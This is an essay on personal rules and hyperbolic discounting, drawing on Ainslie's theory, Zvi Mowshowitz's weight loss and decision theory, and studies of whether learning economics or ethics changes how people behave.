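J keeps eating brownies because he judges each bite on its merits, and no single bite matters much. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) describes a way he might stop even if the brownies stay within reach. J could treat this bite as a test of how he will treat all the others. If he eats it, he has to expect to eat the rest too, so he now stands to lose his whole chance of getting thin. Ainslie uses the term "personal rule" for a policy that makes one choice a precedent for every similar choice.

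People can also resist temptation by keeping their minds off it, which Ainslie calls suppression. He counts Holton's refusal to reconsider as a sophisticated form of suppression. Ainslie thinks suppression takes constant effort, and that the person will eventually ask whether the effort is worth it. A personal rule should still hold when the person asks this, because it changes what they stand to gain or lose.

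### Adding up the series

The person with a k of 1 per day chooses 30 units now over 100 units in three days. Suppose the same choice will recur in ten days and in twenty, and they have to decide today for all three occasions.

| Occasion | Value today of the smaller reward | Value today of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 30/1 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 |
| In ten days | 30/11 = 2.73 | 100/14 = 7.14 |
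| In twenty days | 30/21 = 1.43 | 100/24 = 4.17 |
| All three | 34.2 | 36.3 |

They now prefer to wait, although they are just as impatient as before. The two later choices are far enough away that the larger reward looks much better in each, and this combined advantage outweighs the appeal of taking 30 units now. With only two occasions, the smaller rewards would still have been worth more to them, at 32.7 against 32.1.

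Grouping choices does not change which reward an exponential discounter prefers. If d is 0.6, the person values the smaller reward at 30 and the larger one at 21.6 in today's choice. The ratio is the same in every later choice, so the smaller rewards are worth more to the person however many choices are grouped.

### The trouble with "just this once"

The person could take the 30 units today and wait on the two later occasions, which is worth 30 + 7.1 + 4.2 = 41.3 units and so is more attractive than waiting every time. Ainslie accepts that a plan to indulge once now and behave well ever after will always look best. But it will look best again in ten days, so someone who follows the best-looking plan each time will never wait.

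In Ainslie's theory, people resist making the exception because they doubt whether they would then keep to the rest of the plan. They can't control what they will do later, so they have to predict it, and what they do now is some of their best evidence. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person at different times. Each player would most like to give in while the others hold out, but knows that the others will look at what it did.

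Waiting today has to be fairly strong evidence that the person will wait later. In the example, giving in today gains the person 5 units, and waiting on both later occasions is worth 7.2 units more than giving in on both. Waiting today is therefore better only if it raises the chance of waiting later by about 70 percentage points. With ten further occasions at the same spacing instead of two, 31 points would be enough. A rule that will apply many more times should therefore be easier to keep than one that will apply only a few more times.

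### Experiments with grouped rewards

Rats become more patient when rewards come in groups, although they presumably aren't following a rule. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, let eight rats choose between two levers. One immediately gave between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution, and the other always gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, a single press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row. In those sessions, the rats chose the delayed reward more often, most clearly when the immediate one was between 50 and 100 microlitres.

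Stein and Madden (2021) ran the largest early experiment on people, reported in *Choice bundling, unpacked*. They asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until the two seemed equally good. In some questions, each sum came in three or nine instalments. Stein and Madden kept the totals the same, whereas earlier experiments had let the total grow with the number of rewards, so people in those experiments might have waited only because they discount large sums less steeply.

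| Payments per choice | Average delay per payment at which both options seemed equally good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days |
| 9 | 715 days |

These averages were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts when you add up the values of the separate payments. But individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to show that the predictions and the results were equivalent. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* extended the method to 302 smokers, and grouping had more effect on how they valued delayed losses than on how they valued delayed gains. This is encouraging for Ainslie's theory, because the illnesses that smokers risk are delayed losses.

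In these experiments, one press or click settled the whole series, so nobody could make an exception. People who adopt a personal rule have to group the choices themselves and can stop at any time. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues tested a situation closer to this in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011). Thirty smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town made four choices, two weeks apart, between smaller and larger sums of real money. One group chose freely each time. For another group, the first choice counted for all four. The experimenters suggested that a third group treat each choice as part of a series, but left them free to choose differently later.

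Smokers waited for the larger sum more often when the experimenters imposed or suggested the grouping, and the effect grew as they repeated the choice. Non-smokers showed neither pattern, perhaps because they already tended to think of such choices as a series. This evidence is weak because there were only 30 smokers, split into three groups. In a similar experiment ten years earlier, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that suggesting the grouping made people more patient when choosing between amounts of food, but its effect on choices about money was not statistically significant. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* covers four experiments on grouping, and grouping made people more patient in three of them. Ainslie concedes that the results with small rewards and short series "have not been dramatic".

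Another set of experiments had the opposite result. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental. When the students thought it was a single offer, 57.5 per cent chose a lowbrow film over a more demanding one. When they expected to choose another film the following week, 80 per cent did. The same happened with magazines and snacks. Among women choosing between a large cookie and plain fat-free yogurt, 57 per cent took the cookie when choosing once, and 83 per cent when they expected the same choice a week later. Those who expected a second choice also expected to feel less guilty about taking the cookie.

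Khan and Dhar think that people excuse an indulgence now by assuming that they will do better next time. In one test, 67 per cent of participants predicted that they would choose a serious magazine the following week, but only 36 per cent of a comparable group chose one when the week came. Over two weeks, those who knew about both choices picked the lighter magazine 68 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who didn't, so people were not simply spreading out their treats.

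These findings fit Ainslie's theory better than they first seem to. The smokers in the "suggested" group heard that a first choice usually predicts later ones. The students heard only that another choice was coming, and they made optimistic predictions about what they would choose. They were following the plan worth 41.3 units. Thinking about the whole series appears to help people only if they believe that today's choice predicts the later ones. Otherwise, it appears to give them an excuse to indulge today.

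### How Zvi Mowshowitz lost 100 pounds

The clearest first-hand report of someone using a decision theory to change their conduct comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of LessWrong's New York group. In 2011 he wrote that timeless decision theory had given him control over his eating after repeated attempts at precommitment had failed. He used to stop at a pizza place on the way home from class to buy garlic knots. One day he realized he wouldn't be so fat if he didn't keep buying them. He asked himself whether he would give up all the knots he had ever eaten there to now have the body of someone who had never eaten them. He clearly would, so he walked past, and he never went in for a snack again.

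Ainslie's dieter still discounts future rewards but counts more of them. Mowshowitz instead removed the delay by imagining that the habit's costs and benefits had both already arrived. In the earlier example, this means comparing 30 units now with 100 units now.

He then extended the method. For each meal, he decided how much food was worth the long-term harm and forbade himself to eat more. When he was tempted, he reminded himself that he would make the same decision next time, so he was really deciding what he would always do. He cut out one of his three daily meals and every snack except water, which reduced his intake by more than a third. He also weighed himself every day and tightened or relaxed the rules according to the result. Exercise made no measurable difference to his weight, so he left it for later.

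Mowshowitz did all this years before he came across timeless decision theory on LessWrong and recognised it in what he had done, so his experience can't show that adopting a decision theory in advance changes what people do. At most, it shows that someone can reason in roughly the way the theory recommends and act on the result, and that the theory later helped him describe his method and apply it elsewhere.

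He also warned that diets like his almost never work, and suggested five reasons why his did. He had unusually strong willpower in this area, already liked making and keeping rules, and fully believed in what he was doing. His circumstances allowed him to put up with hunger for a while, and he thought of every change as permanent from the start. Any of these might explain much of his success without a decision theory.

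A commenter offered a rival explanation. Self-help books often ask readers to weigh a habit against its long-term results, but Mowshowitz had moved the comparison into the past. He could ask what his present body would be like if he had skipped all those snacks, instead of imagining an abstract future in which he was thin. The commenter thought this vivid, concrete comparison had almost certainly produced the result, and that timeless decision theory had nothing to do with it. "Almost certainly" is too strong for a single case in which so much changed at once. The explanation fits the moment at the pizza place well, but it fits the following months less well, since by then he was relying on the thought that he would decide the same way next time.

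Other readers got mixed results from the same idea. One had started flossing every night by telling themselves that whatever they did tonight was probably what they would do every night. Another had thought along these lines before and still suffered from akrasia. A third made the trade-off explicit and concluded that they would rather keep the cheesecake and fried food. That is still a good use of the method, which is to choose for the whole series, whichever series one prefers.

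Mowshowitz's rules were also much more specific than the theory. They required him to walk past one shop, eat two meals a day and drink only water in between. This is what pjeby would have predicted, since Mowshowitz seems to have used the general idea to arrive at concrete commitments, and then kept those. A personal rule like these covers many occasions but specifies the act, whereas someone who has resolved to follow a decision theory still has to work out what to do.

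### Moods, exceptions and lapses

*TDT for Humans*, part of a thirty-day online series called Hammertime, turns Mowshowitz's method into a general instruction to precommit, with every decision, to making the same one in all conceptually similar situations. The writer encourages readers to try this for a week, but thinks people who apply it literally have to deceive themselves, because they are much less consistent than the agents in the theory.

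This is difficult partly because people want different things in different moods. The writer calls these moods "spirits" and describes being unusually nasty for a day after watching a season of *Game of Thrones* on a long flight. A person who calmly decides to skip dessert may later be tired, lonely or celebrating. They can't guarantee what they will choose then, and they may not be able to predict when they will be in such a mood.

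People can also exempt a case by deciding that it isn't "similar" to the others, since someone who wants an exception can always find a difference. *TDT for Humans* borrows the term "conceptual gerrymandering" for this. In reply to a reader, the writer pointed out a difference that is nearly always present. People eat most of their food without thinking about it, so the times when a dieter decides consciously are already unusual, and a good decision then may be weak evidence of how they eat the rest of the time.

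Ainslie thinks some exceptions don't damage a rule. A runner who stays in during a storm can go out the next day with the habit intact, but one who stays in because they don't feel like running has an excuse they could use every morning. A smoker might safely allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, as long as she won't start treating other days as special too. The safest rules have what Ainslie calls bright lines, boundaries that leave little to argue about. He cites research on Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and feel no urge to that day, despite strong urges at other times. Their rule also has the support of a religion and a community, which a private diet lacks.

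Dieters have a harder time finding a bright line than drinkers, because they can't give up eating. In *How to lose weight with economics, and why it's so damn hard*, Solman (2018) asked Ainslie for diet advice. Ainslie said that people keep making exceptions "just this once" until they see each snack as a test case, but that a person who wants the snack can often see why this one isn't a test case. Solman went a month without dessert and lost a few pounds.

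A rule that treats each choice as deciding every similar choice can collapse after a single lapse. Addicts who give in after a period of abstinence often feel suddenly less able to resist the next temptation, which psychologists call the abstinence violation effect. Researchers have described it in dieters and smokers as well as alcoholics. Ainslie cites a 1977 experiment suggesting that alcoholics' craving after a first drink depends on believing that they have drunk alcohol, whether or not they have. If so, much of the harm from a lapse comes from the change in what people expect of themselves.

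The damage from one failure can spread to other situations. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She may take this as a bad sign about her shyness in general, and decide not to try again in case she fails and loses confidence elsewhere too. She then treats "I can't talk in class" as a boundary, giving up on this resolution to protect her others.

A reader of *TDT for Humans* made a similar objection from experience. If you take one missed gym visit as showing that you are the kind of person who doesn't go, it can set off a spiral of shame that makes the next visit harder. The reader thought many people first need to learn the opposite lesson, that one missed visit is only one missed visit. They suggested replacing "you will make the same decision in all similar situations", which is untrue, with the claim that deciding one way now makes you more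 likely to decide the same way later.

*TDT for Humans* came after a similar but weaker rule from the same writer, called the Ten Percent Shift. It assumes that each repetition makes a choice easier by a tenth of the original effort. If going to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first day, it takes 90 on the second and 80 on the third, and after ten visits it takes none. Under this rule, people should therefore act as if a single choice gave them a tenth of the value of making it indefinitely, so one refusal of garlic knots is worth 10 pounds instead of 100. Someone who has made the same choice ten times has probably made it in several moods and slightly different situations, which leaves less room for claiming that the next case is different.

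The number is invented, and one reader thought 1 per cent was closer to their own experience. The weaker rule is more honest than the original and makes a single lapse less alarming, but it gives people less reason to resist. In the example with ten further occasions, always waiting later is worth about 16 units more than always giving in. A tenth of that is 1.6 units, less than the 5 units the person loses by waiting today.

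### Does one choice cause the next?

Causal decision theorists care whether today's choice makes tomorrow's more likely or only reveals something about the person that will also affect tomorrow's choice. Suppose people who wait today have a 90 per cent chance of waiting on each later occasion, and people who give in have a 10 per cent chance. An evidential agent that learns nothing else about itself counts the full difference of 80 percentage points. In the example with three occasions, this is worth 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.7 units, so the agent gives up the extra 5 units and waits. If half of the difference comes from character that people already had, a causal agent counts only the 40 points that its choice would bring about. These are worth 2.9 units, so it takes the 30 units now.

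If existing character explained all of the difference, the case would have the structure of the smoking lesion problem. Giving in would be bad news about the future but wouldn't make it worse, so a causal theorist would think it foolish to hold out just to avoid the news. Anyone who recommends a personal rule to a causal theorist therefore has to show that keeping the rule affects the future.

Ainslie uses a thought experiment to argue that a choice matters as a precedent. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she has no reason to refuse it. She also has no reason to refuse if the angel says she will never smoke again after today, since one more will do her no harm. Refusing seems worth the effort only if it is uncertain whether she will smoke in the future. Khan and Dhar tested a situation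 close to the second one. When they told people that next week's snack would be yogurt, 90 per cent took the cookie this week, compared with 70 per cent of those who expected to choose again.

Ainslie concludes that the cigarette can't matter through any physical effect on later choices. The example doesn't establish this, because the angel cuts every connection between this cigarette and later ones by fixing the smoker's future. If one cigarette would have revived her addiction, the angel's promise removes that danger too. The example shows that the value of refusing depends on a link between present and future choices, but not whether that link is causal.

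Other parts of Ainslie's theory suggest that much of the link between today's choice and later ones is causal. A smoker who remembers giving in has less confidence that she can quit, so she has less to gain by refusing the next cigarette and is more likely to smoke it. The abstinence violation effect is an extreme case of this. Repetition may also make refusing easier, as the Ten Percent Shift assumes. A causal theorist can count all of these as effects of today's choice and may have good reason to keep a personal rule.

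The same reasoning won't persuade a causal agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Its choice can affect its confidence and its later choices, but the predictor has already acted. If the agent expected to play many more times against predictors who studied its record, taking one box now could gain it more in later games than it loses in this one. In a single game, it loses nothing by breaking a personal rule to take one box. *Models of preference reversals and personal rules* (Arló-Costa, 2005) examines whether Ainslie's account of the will could solve Newcomb's problem. On a causal reading, the account seems to need a series of games to do so.

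A functional agent that reaches its decision in the same way on all three occasions is in effect choosing for all of them, so it compares 36.3 with 34.2 and waits. It doesn't have to estimate how far one choice affects the next. Functional decision theory can therefore help a hyperbolic discounter who faces the same temptation repeatedly, even though it can't make someone at the moment of temptation want what they wanted ten days earlier. This works only if the occasions are alike in every way that affects the decision, and for people they often aren't, because moods and excuses vary.

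Whether one cigarette leads the smoker to smoke more depends partly on what she believes about that link. A lapse damages her confidence because she takes it as a sign of what she will do next. If she stopped seeing it that way, a lapse would do less harm, but she would also have less reason to refuse a cigarette.

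## Do people who accept a general principle behave differently?

Mowshowitz turned his idea into rules about particular shops and meals before it changed what he ate. Accepting a general principle without making such rules may or may not change how someone acts. Researchers have hardly studied people who adopt a decision theory, so the closest evidence comes from people who learn economists' rules for making choices or who study ethics.

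People who have studied a general principle can fail to act on it for several reasons. They may not have accepted it, they may accept it but not notice that it applies to what they are doing, or they may notice and act against it anyway (akrasia). Few studies measure all three, so when a group that has studied a principle behaves like everyone else, it is often unclear why.

### Learning to ignore sunk costs

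A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and can't get back. Suppose you have tickets for a basketball game in a nearby city, but the star player has dropped out, the other team looks weak and it has started to snow. Many people would go anyway so as not to waste the tickets. An economist would say that the money is gone whether you go or not, so you should go only if the game is still worth the drive. Ignoring sunk costs is a general rule about how to choose, so learning it is one of the closest available parallels to adopting a decision theory.

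*Can Reasoning Be Taught?* describes experiments in which Nisbett and his colleagues taught college students this rule and a related one in less than an hour. Two weeks later they contacted the students, pretending to run an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked nothing like the training problems. The trained students still applied the rules more often than untrained ones. Because of the disguise, the students had to notice for themselves that the rules were relevant.

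The students were still answering questions, though, and nobody observed them deciding whether to drive through the snow. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990), Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett say that training affected people's reasoning and their "reported behavior". Training could change what people report without changing what they do, because people who have just learned that it is foolish to sit through a bad film may become less willing to admit that they did.

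Economics professors apply these rules much more often than biologists or humanities professors, in both personal choices and policy questions. Students who have taken a single economics course apply them no more often than students who have taken none. Nisbett also found that professors who regularly use the rules have higher salaries, and that students who use them get better grades than their admission test scores predict. He takes this as evidence that the rules help people, but organised people may both get good grades and like such rules.

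Nisbett and his colleagues had similar success teaching the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples are usually better guides. Some people learned it in the abstract, from urns of coloured balls. Others learned it from everyday problems, such as whether a school leaver should trust his own one-day visits to two colleges or the longer experience of friends who study there. Both methods helped people with new everyday problems, and combining them worked best. So people can learn a general rule and then recognise cases it covers. But these problems involve no temptation, and pjeby had already accepted that general commitments might be enough in such cases.

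More recent results are modest. For *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025) gave 256 students at the University of Texas at Austin eight imaginary scenarios, including a wedding toast, an investment and a relationship, at the start of a course and again immediately after a short lesson on sunk costs. The average score for how much sunk costs influenced their answers fell from 10.4 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 40. The fall was statistically significant only among students who had taken economics before. The study had no comparison group without the lesson, and too few students completed a survey at the end of term to show whether the change lasted. Bishop and colleagues (2026) note in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* that earlier studies have typically shown reductions in the sunk-cost bias over only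 a few weeks.

### Does economics make people less cooperative?

Economics students also learn why a self-interested player should defect in a prisoner's dilemma. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) used a version with the same payoffs, in dollars, as the game between a program and its copy. Defecting pays $1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A causal agent uses the same argument to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Students who learn to defect for this reason are therefore learning part of causal decision theory, along with an assumption that players care only about their own money.

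Frank and colleagues had students meet in groups of three, talk, and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two for real money. Nobody could find out what anyone else had chosen. Economics majors defected 60 per cent of the time and other students 39 per cent. But most of this difference came from groups in which players were not allowed to make promises about the game.

| | Economics majors who defected | Other students who defected |
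|---|---|---|
| Promises not allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% |

Economics majors who could promise to cooperate defected almost as rarely as everyone else, even though the promises were unenforceable and breaking one still paid $1 more. Extra time to talk without promising had a much smaller effect. This fits pjeby's view fairly well, since a promise to do one specific thing for one specific person seems to have outweighed whatever general theory the students had learned. The promise also gave them a moral reason to cooperate, which a private resolution might not.

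Economics majors may differ from other students because less cooperative people choose to study economics, rather than because of their courses. Frank and colleagues offered some evidence that the teaching matters. When students could not make promises, older students in other subjects defected less than younger ones (40 against 54 per cent), while older economics majors defected almost as much as younger ones (70 against 74 per cent). However, this compared different students rather than the same students over time, and Frank and colleagues considered it weaker than their evidence that economics majors and other students differ.

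In *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, Frey and Meier (2005) examined 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students at the University of Zurich, which asks students every term whether they want to add a few francs to their fees for two funds that help other students. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 62 per cent of the time, and other students 69 per cent. The gap was already there when new students made their first decision, before they had attended any lectures. When Frey and Meier followed the same individuals over time, they found no sign that studying economics made them less generous. The less generous group was almost entirely business students.

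Other studies that try to isolate the effect of teaching have mostly found little. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, had students play games for real money before and after a term of intermediate microeconomics, and compared them with students taking a nutrition course. They found no discernible effect on selfishness or on how selfish students expected others to be. In his account of the study, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi adds that the economics students were slightly less generous from the start. Chen, Lin and Wang (2021), in *The causal impact of economics education on decision-making*, compared Chinese students just above and just below the exam score needed to enter economics and business courses. The two groups, who should be alike in most other ways, played trust and bargaining games similarly.

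*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) is an exception. It analyses games that 218 Berlin students played in 2010. New business students were about twice as likely as new social work students to keep all the money, and business students near the end of their degrees were about three times as likely. The new and older business students were different people, so some of the difference between them may reflect who stayed on the course. But the two groups did not clearly differ in questionnaires about their broader values. If the training had an effect, it may have changed how students thought people should play these games more than what they cared about.

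The clearest evidence of an effect comes from an experiment in which students read a lesson minutes before they acted on it. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee had 276 students at Santa Clara University play several games for money, read a randomly assigned lesson, and play the games again. One lesson explained how to find the best move, assuming that everyone is self-interested and wants the largest payment. A control lesson explained only how economists design games.

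| Game | Before and after the self-interest lesson | Before and after the control lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: average offer out of $20 | $8.76, then $4.70 | $8.37, then $7.76 |
| Dictator game: average gift out of $20 | $4.89, then $3.10 | $5.07, then $4.72 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share defecting | 59%, then 82% | 63%, then 74% |
| Public-goods game: average contribution out of $20 | $6.99, then $5.99 | $6.83, then $6.45 |

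The lesson discussed only the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, but it also reduced gifts in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another. It had no clear effect in the public-goods game, where each dollar a player put into a shared pot returned 37.5 cents to that player and to each of three others. A player who followed the lesson's reasoning would therefore put in nothing. Among students who correctly answered questions about how the game worked, the lesson seemed to reduce contributions, although the evidence was weak. Some of the other students may have accepted the reasoning without seeing that it applied.

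It is hard to reconcile such a large effect after a few minutes' reading with no effect after a whole course. The lesson was titled "How to play games such as those you just played", so students may have taken it as advice about the next few minutes. If so, a principle may affect people most when they have just read it and can see exactly where to use it. Someone who adopts a decision theory years before meeting Newcomb's predictor has neither advantage.

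Games may also be a poor guide to what people do elsewhere. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students returned 18 of the 32 left before economics classes and 10 of the 32 left before other classes. This is weak evidence that economics students are more honest, because the sample is small, but it counts against their being much less honest. The systematic review *Self-selection or indoctrination in the study of (standard) economics* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023) reports that most researchers favour self-selection as the explanation for differences between economists and others, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

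### How ethics professors behave

If thinking hard about principles makes people act on them, moral philosophers should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested this for years, usually by comparing professors who specialise in ethics with other philosophers and with professors outside philosophy.

Some measures of ethicists' behaviour don't rely on self-report. *Do Ethicists and Political Philosophers Vote More Often Than Other Professors?* (2010) used official records covering eight years of voting. Ethicists voted about as often as other philosophers and professors in general, while political scientists voted 10 to 15 per cent more often. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that obscure ethics books, which mostly philosophers would borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books on other areas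 of philosophy. It isn't known who took them, and perhaps ethics books are simply in greater demand.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) combined a survey of several hundred professors in five US states with some direct checks. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked for opinions on such matters as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and then asked what people actually did. They also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies. Ethicists behaved no better overall, and their conduct did not match their stated opinions more closely than other professors' did. The widest gap concerned meat:

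| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

In this case, the step that failed was clearly acting on the principle. Many more ethicists than other professors accepted it, and someone who believes that eating beef is wrong will almost certainly notice that a steak is beef. But the ethicists reported eating meat about as often as other philosophers, and the difference between them and professors in other fields could have been due to chance.

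Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better on most measures. Vegetarianism was the exception. Ethicists disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Studying ethics could still affect how ethicists behave, since nobody knows how they would have behaved in another career. Perhaps people who worry about their own conduct are drawn to ethics and the subject does help them, or perhaps philosophers get better at finding excuses as they get better at argument. Schwitzgebel has suggested a simpler explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them. On this view, an ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong would still eat it as long as respectable colleagues do.

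### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel then worked with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer on what they intended as the first controlled study of whether ordinary ethics classes change behaviour outside the classroom. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion.

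In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent afterwards. In the control group it stayed at 52 per cent. The students were buying their usual lunches, so they had little reason to choose food to impress their teachers.

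A follow-up by the same three philosophers also found that new students bought less meat. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante got a similar result at another American college with a talk about the effects of meat on health and the climate. They kept tracking what the students bought, and the reduction of about five percentage points was still there three years later.

These results are compatible with the ones about professors, partly because a fall of seven percentage points is easy to see in thousands of receipts but would be easy to miss in a survey that asks a few hundred people about one dinner. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, ethicists reported eating meat at that dinner at a rate eight points lower than professors outside philosophy, but four points higher than other philosophers, who also thought worse of meat than most people do.

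The studies also made different comparisons. The students in the class differed from the control group only in what they had just studied, whereas ethicists differ from other professors in many ways that might hide an effect. The class covered one practice, which the students could change at their next meal, while a career in ethics covers hundreds of questions, many with no practical answer. Discussing meat for 50 minutes may also have changed what students believed about each other's opinions. If people do aim to be about as good as their peers, this could have mattered as much as the arguments. The researchers said they couldn't tell which part of the teaching had worked.

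The meat class is encouraging for someone who wants to adopt a decision theory, but it is not very close to their case. "Don't eat factory-farmed meat" is a principle, but it also names the act to avoid, and students are reminded of it whenever they read a lunch menu. It is much closer to Mowshowitz's rule about garlic knots than to a theory that people have to apply to work out what to do. Even so, the share of students who accepted the principle was 14 percentage points higher than in the control group, while meat purchases fell by only half as much. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many students who accepted the principle still ate meat at least some of the time.

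### Failing to notice that a principle applies

In an experiment published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson studied people who had a principle fresh in their minds. They asked 40 students at a theological seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to give it. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man whom two religious men have passed by. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

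Of the students who were in no hurry, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were already late. The subject of the talk had no statistically significant effect, although 53 per cent of those preparing to speak on the parable offered help and 29 per cent of those preparing to speak about jobs did. The experiment had only 40 participants, so it might have been too small to detect a real effect of the parable.

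Presumably all of these students believed in helping people in distress. Darley and Batson thought that some of those in a hurry did not see the situation as one that called for a decision, while others saw the man's distress but felt torn because the experimenter was depending on them. A better commitment to the principle would have helped the first group only if it also made them more likely to recognise that the principle applied to a man in a doorway.

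### Appearing fair without being fair

Batson's later experiments come closest to testing pjeby's claim that committing to be a good person leads to hypocrisy. Batson defined moral hypocrisy as wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) describes experiments in which participants divided two tasks between themselves and another person. One task offered the chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Participants were told that the other person, who was fictitious, would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. When the experimenters said nothing about fairness, most participants gave themselves the better task, although hardly any thought this was the most moral choice.

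In a later version, the instructions said that most people considered it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin, and the experimenters left a coin in the room. About half of the participants tossed it, and about nine in ten of those gave themselves the better task, though a fair coin should have given it to them about half the time. Some had presumably ignored the result, tossed again, or decided afterwards what heads meant. Labelling the sides of the coin to rule out that last possibility made little difference.

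These participants accepted the principle and noticed that it applied, since they tossed the coin. People who scored higher on questionnaires about moral responsibility were more likely to toss the coin, but those who tossed it were no more likely to let the other person have the better task. This supports pjeby's suspicion that seeing oneself as a moral person can make someone look better without making them behave better. But nobody in the experiment had committed to anything beforehand, and the groups were small, often just 10 or 20 people.

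Seating participants in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, did remove the bias in the coin flips. This is some evidence against pjeby's view, because if thinking about oneself always produced flattering self-deception, the mirror should have made the bias worse. Instead, it seems to have made it harder for participants to ignore the gap between the rule and the result.

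### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is psychologists' term for the idea that people who have done something good, or feel good about themselves, then allow themselves to behave worse. The students who chose a large cookie because they expected to eat yogurt the following week did something similar, except that their good behaviour had not happened yet.

In a prominent 2009 study, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using words such as "caring" and "generous", words such as "selfish" and "greedy", or neutral words. The students could then donate to charity. Those who had used the flattering words gave an average of $1.07, compared with $2.71 for the neutral words and $5.30 for the unflattering ones. If this result were reliable, a person who resolved to be good and often thought of themselves as good might become less generous.

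Irene Blanken and her colleagues tried to replicate Sachdeva's results three times, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. In 2015, Blanken's team also combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies tend to overstate effects, because journals are less likely to accept null results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected the same data for this bias in 2019, one method gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is close to zero. A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found that licensing was much stronger when other people could observe what participants did. Licensing may therefore depend more on a good reputation than on a good self-image.

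These experiments also differ from what pjeby described. Writing a flattering story or recalling a good deed is different from resolving to act well, which gives people a standard they can fail to meet. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz found in 2012 that people who recalled their moral behaviour in concrete detail then tended to do less good, while those who thought about it abstractly tended to keep behaving the same way. This is only one set of studies in an unreliable field, but it conflicts with pjeby's view that people who think of their goodness in the abstract are the most likely to become hypocrites.

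### "Vote" or "be a voter"

One of pjeby's opponents argued that a sense of identity can motivate people to act well. Christopher Bryan, Gregory Walton and their colleagues tested a similar idea in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (2011). Shortly before an election, they gave registered voters a survey that asked how important it was to them either "to vote" or "to be a voter". They checked official records to see who had voted.

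| Election | Turnout after "to vote" | Turnout after "to be a voter" |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential election, 88 people in California | 82% | 96% |
| 2009 governor's election, 214 people in New Jersey | 79% | 90% |

These would be very large effects for changing a verb to a noun, since campaigns work hard to raise turnout by even one or two percentage points. Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and colleagues repeated the test on about 4,400 people before primary elections in 2014 and found no effect. Bryan and his colleagues replied that these were dull contests in which few people would care about being a voter. After later replications, they also argued that choices in the design and analysis of the new studies had hidden a real effect. Gerber, Huber and Albert Fang then designed another replication to meet these objections and again found no effect. The wording might matter in some elections,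 but an effect as large as the original seems very unlikely.

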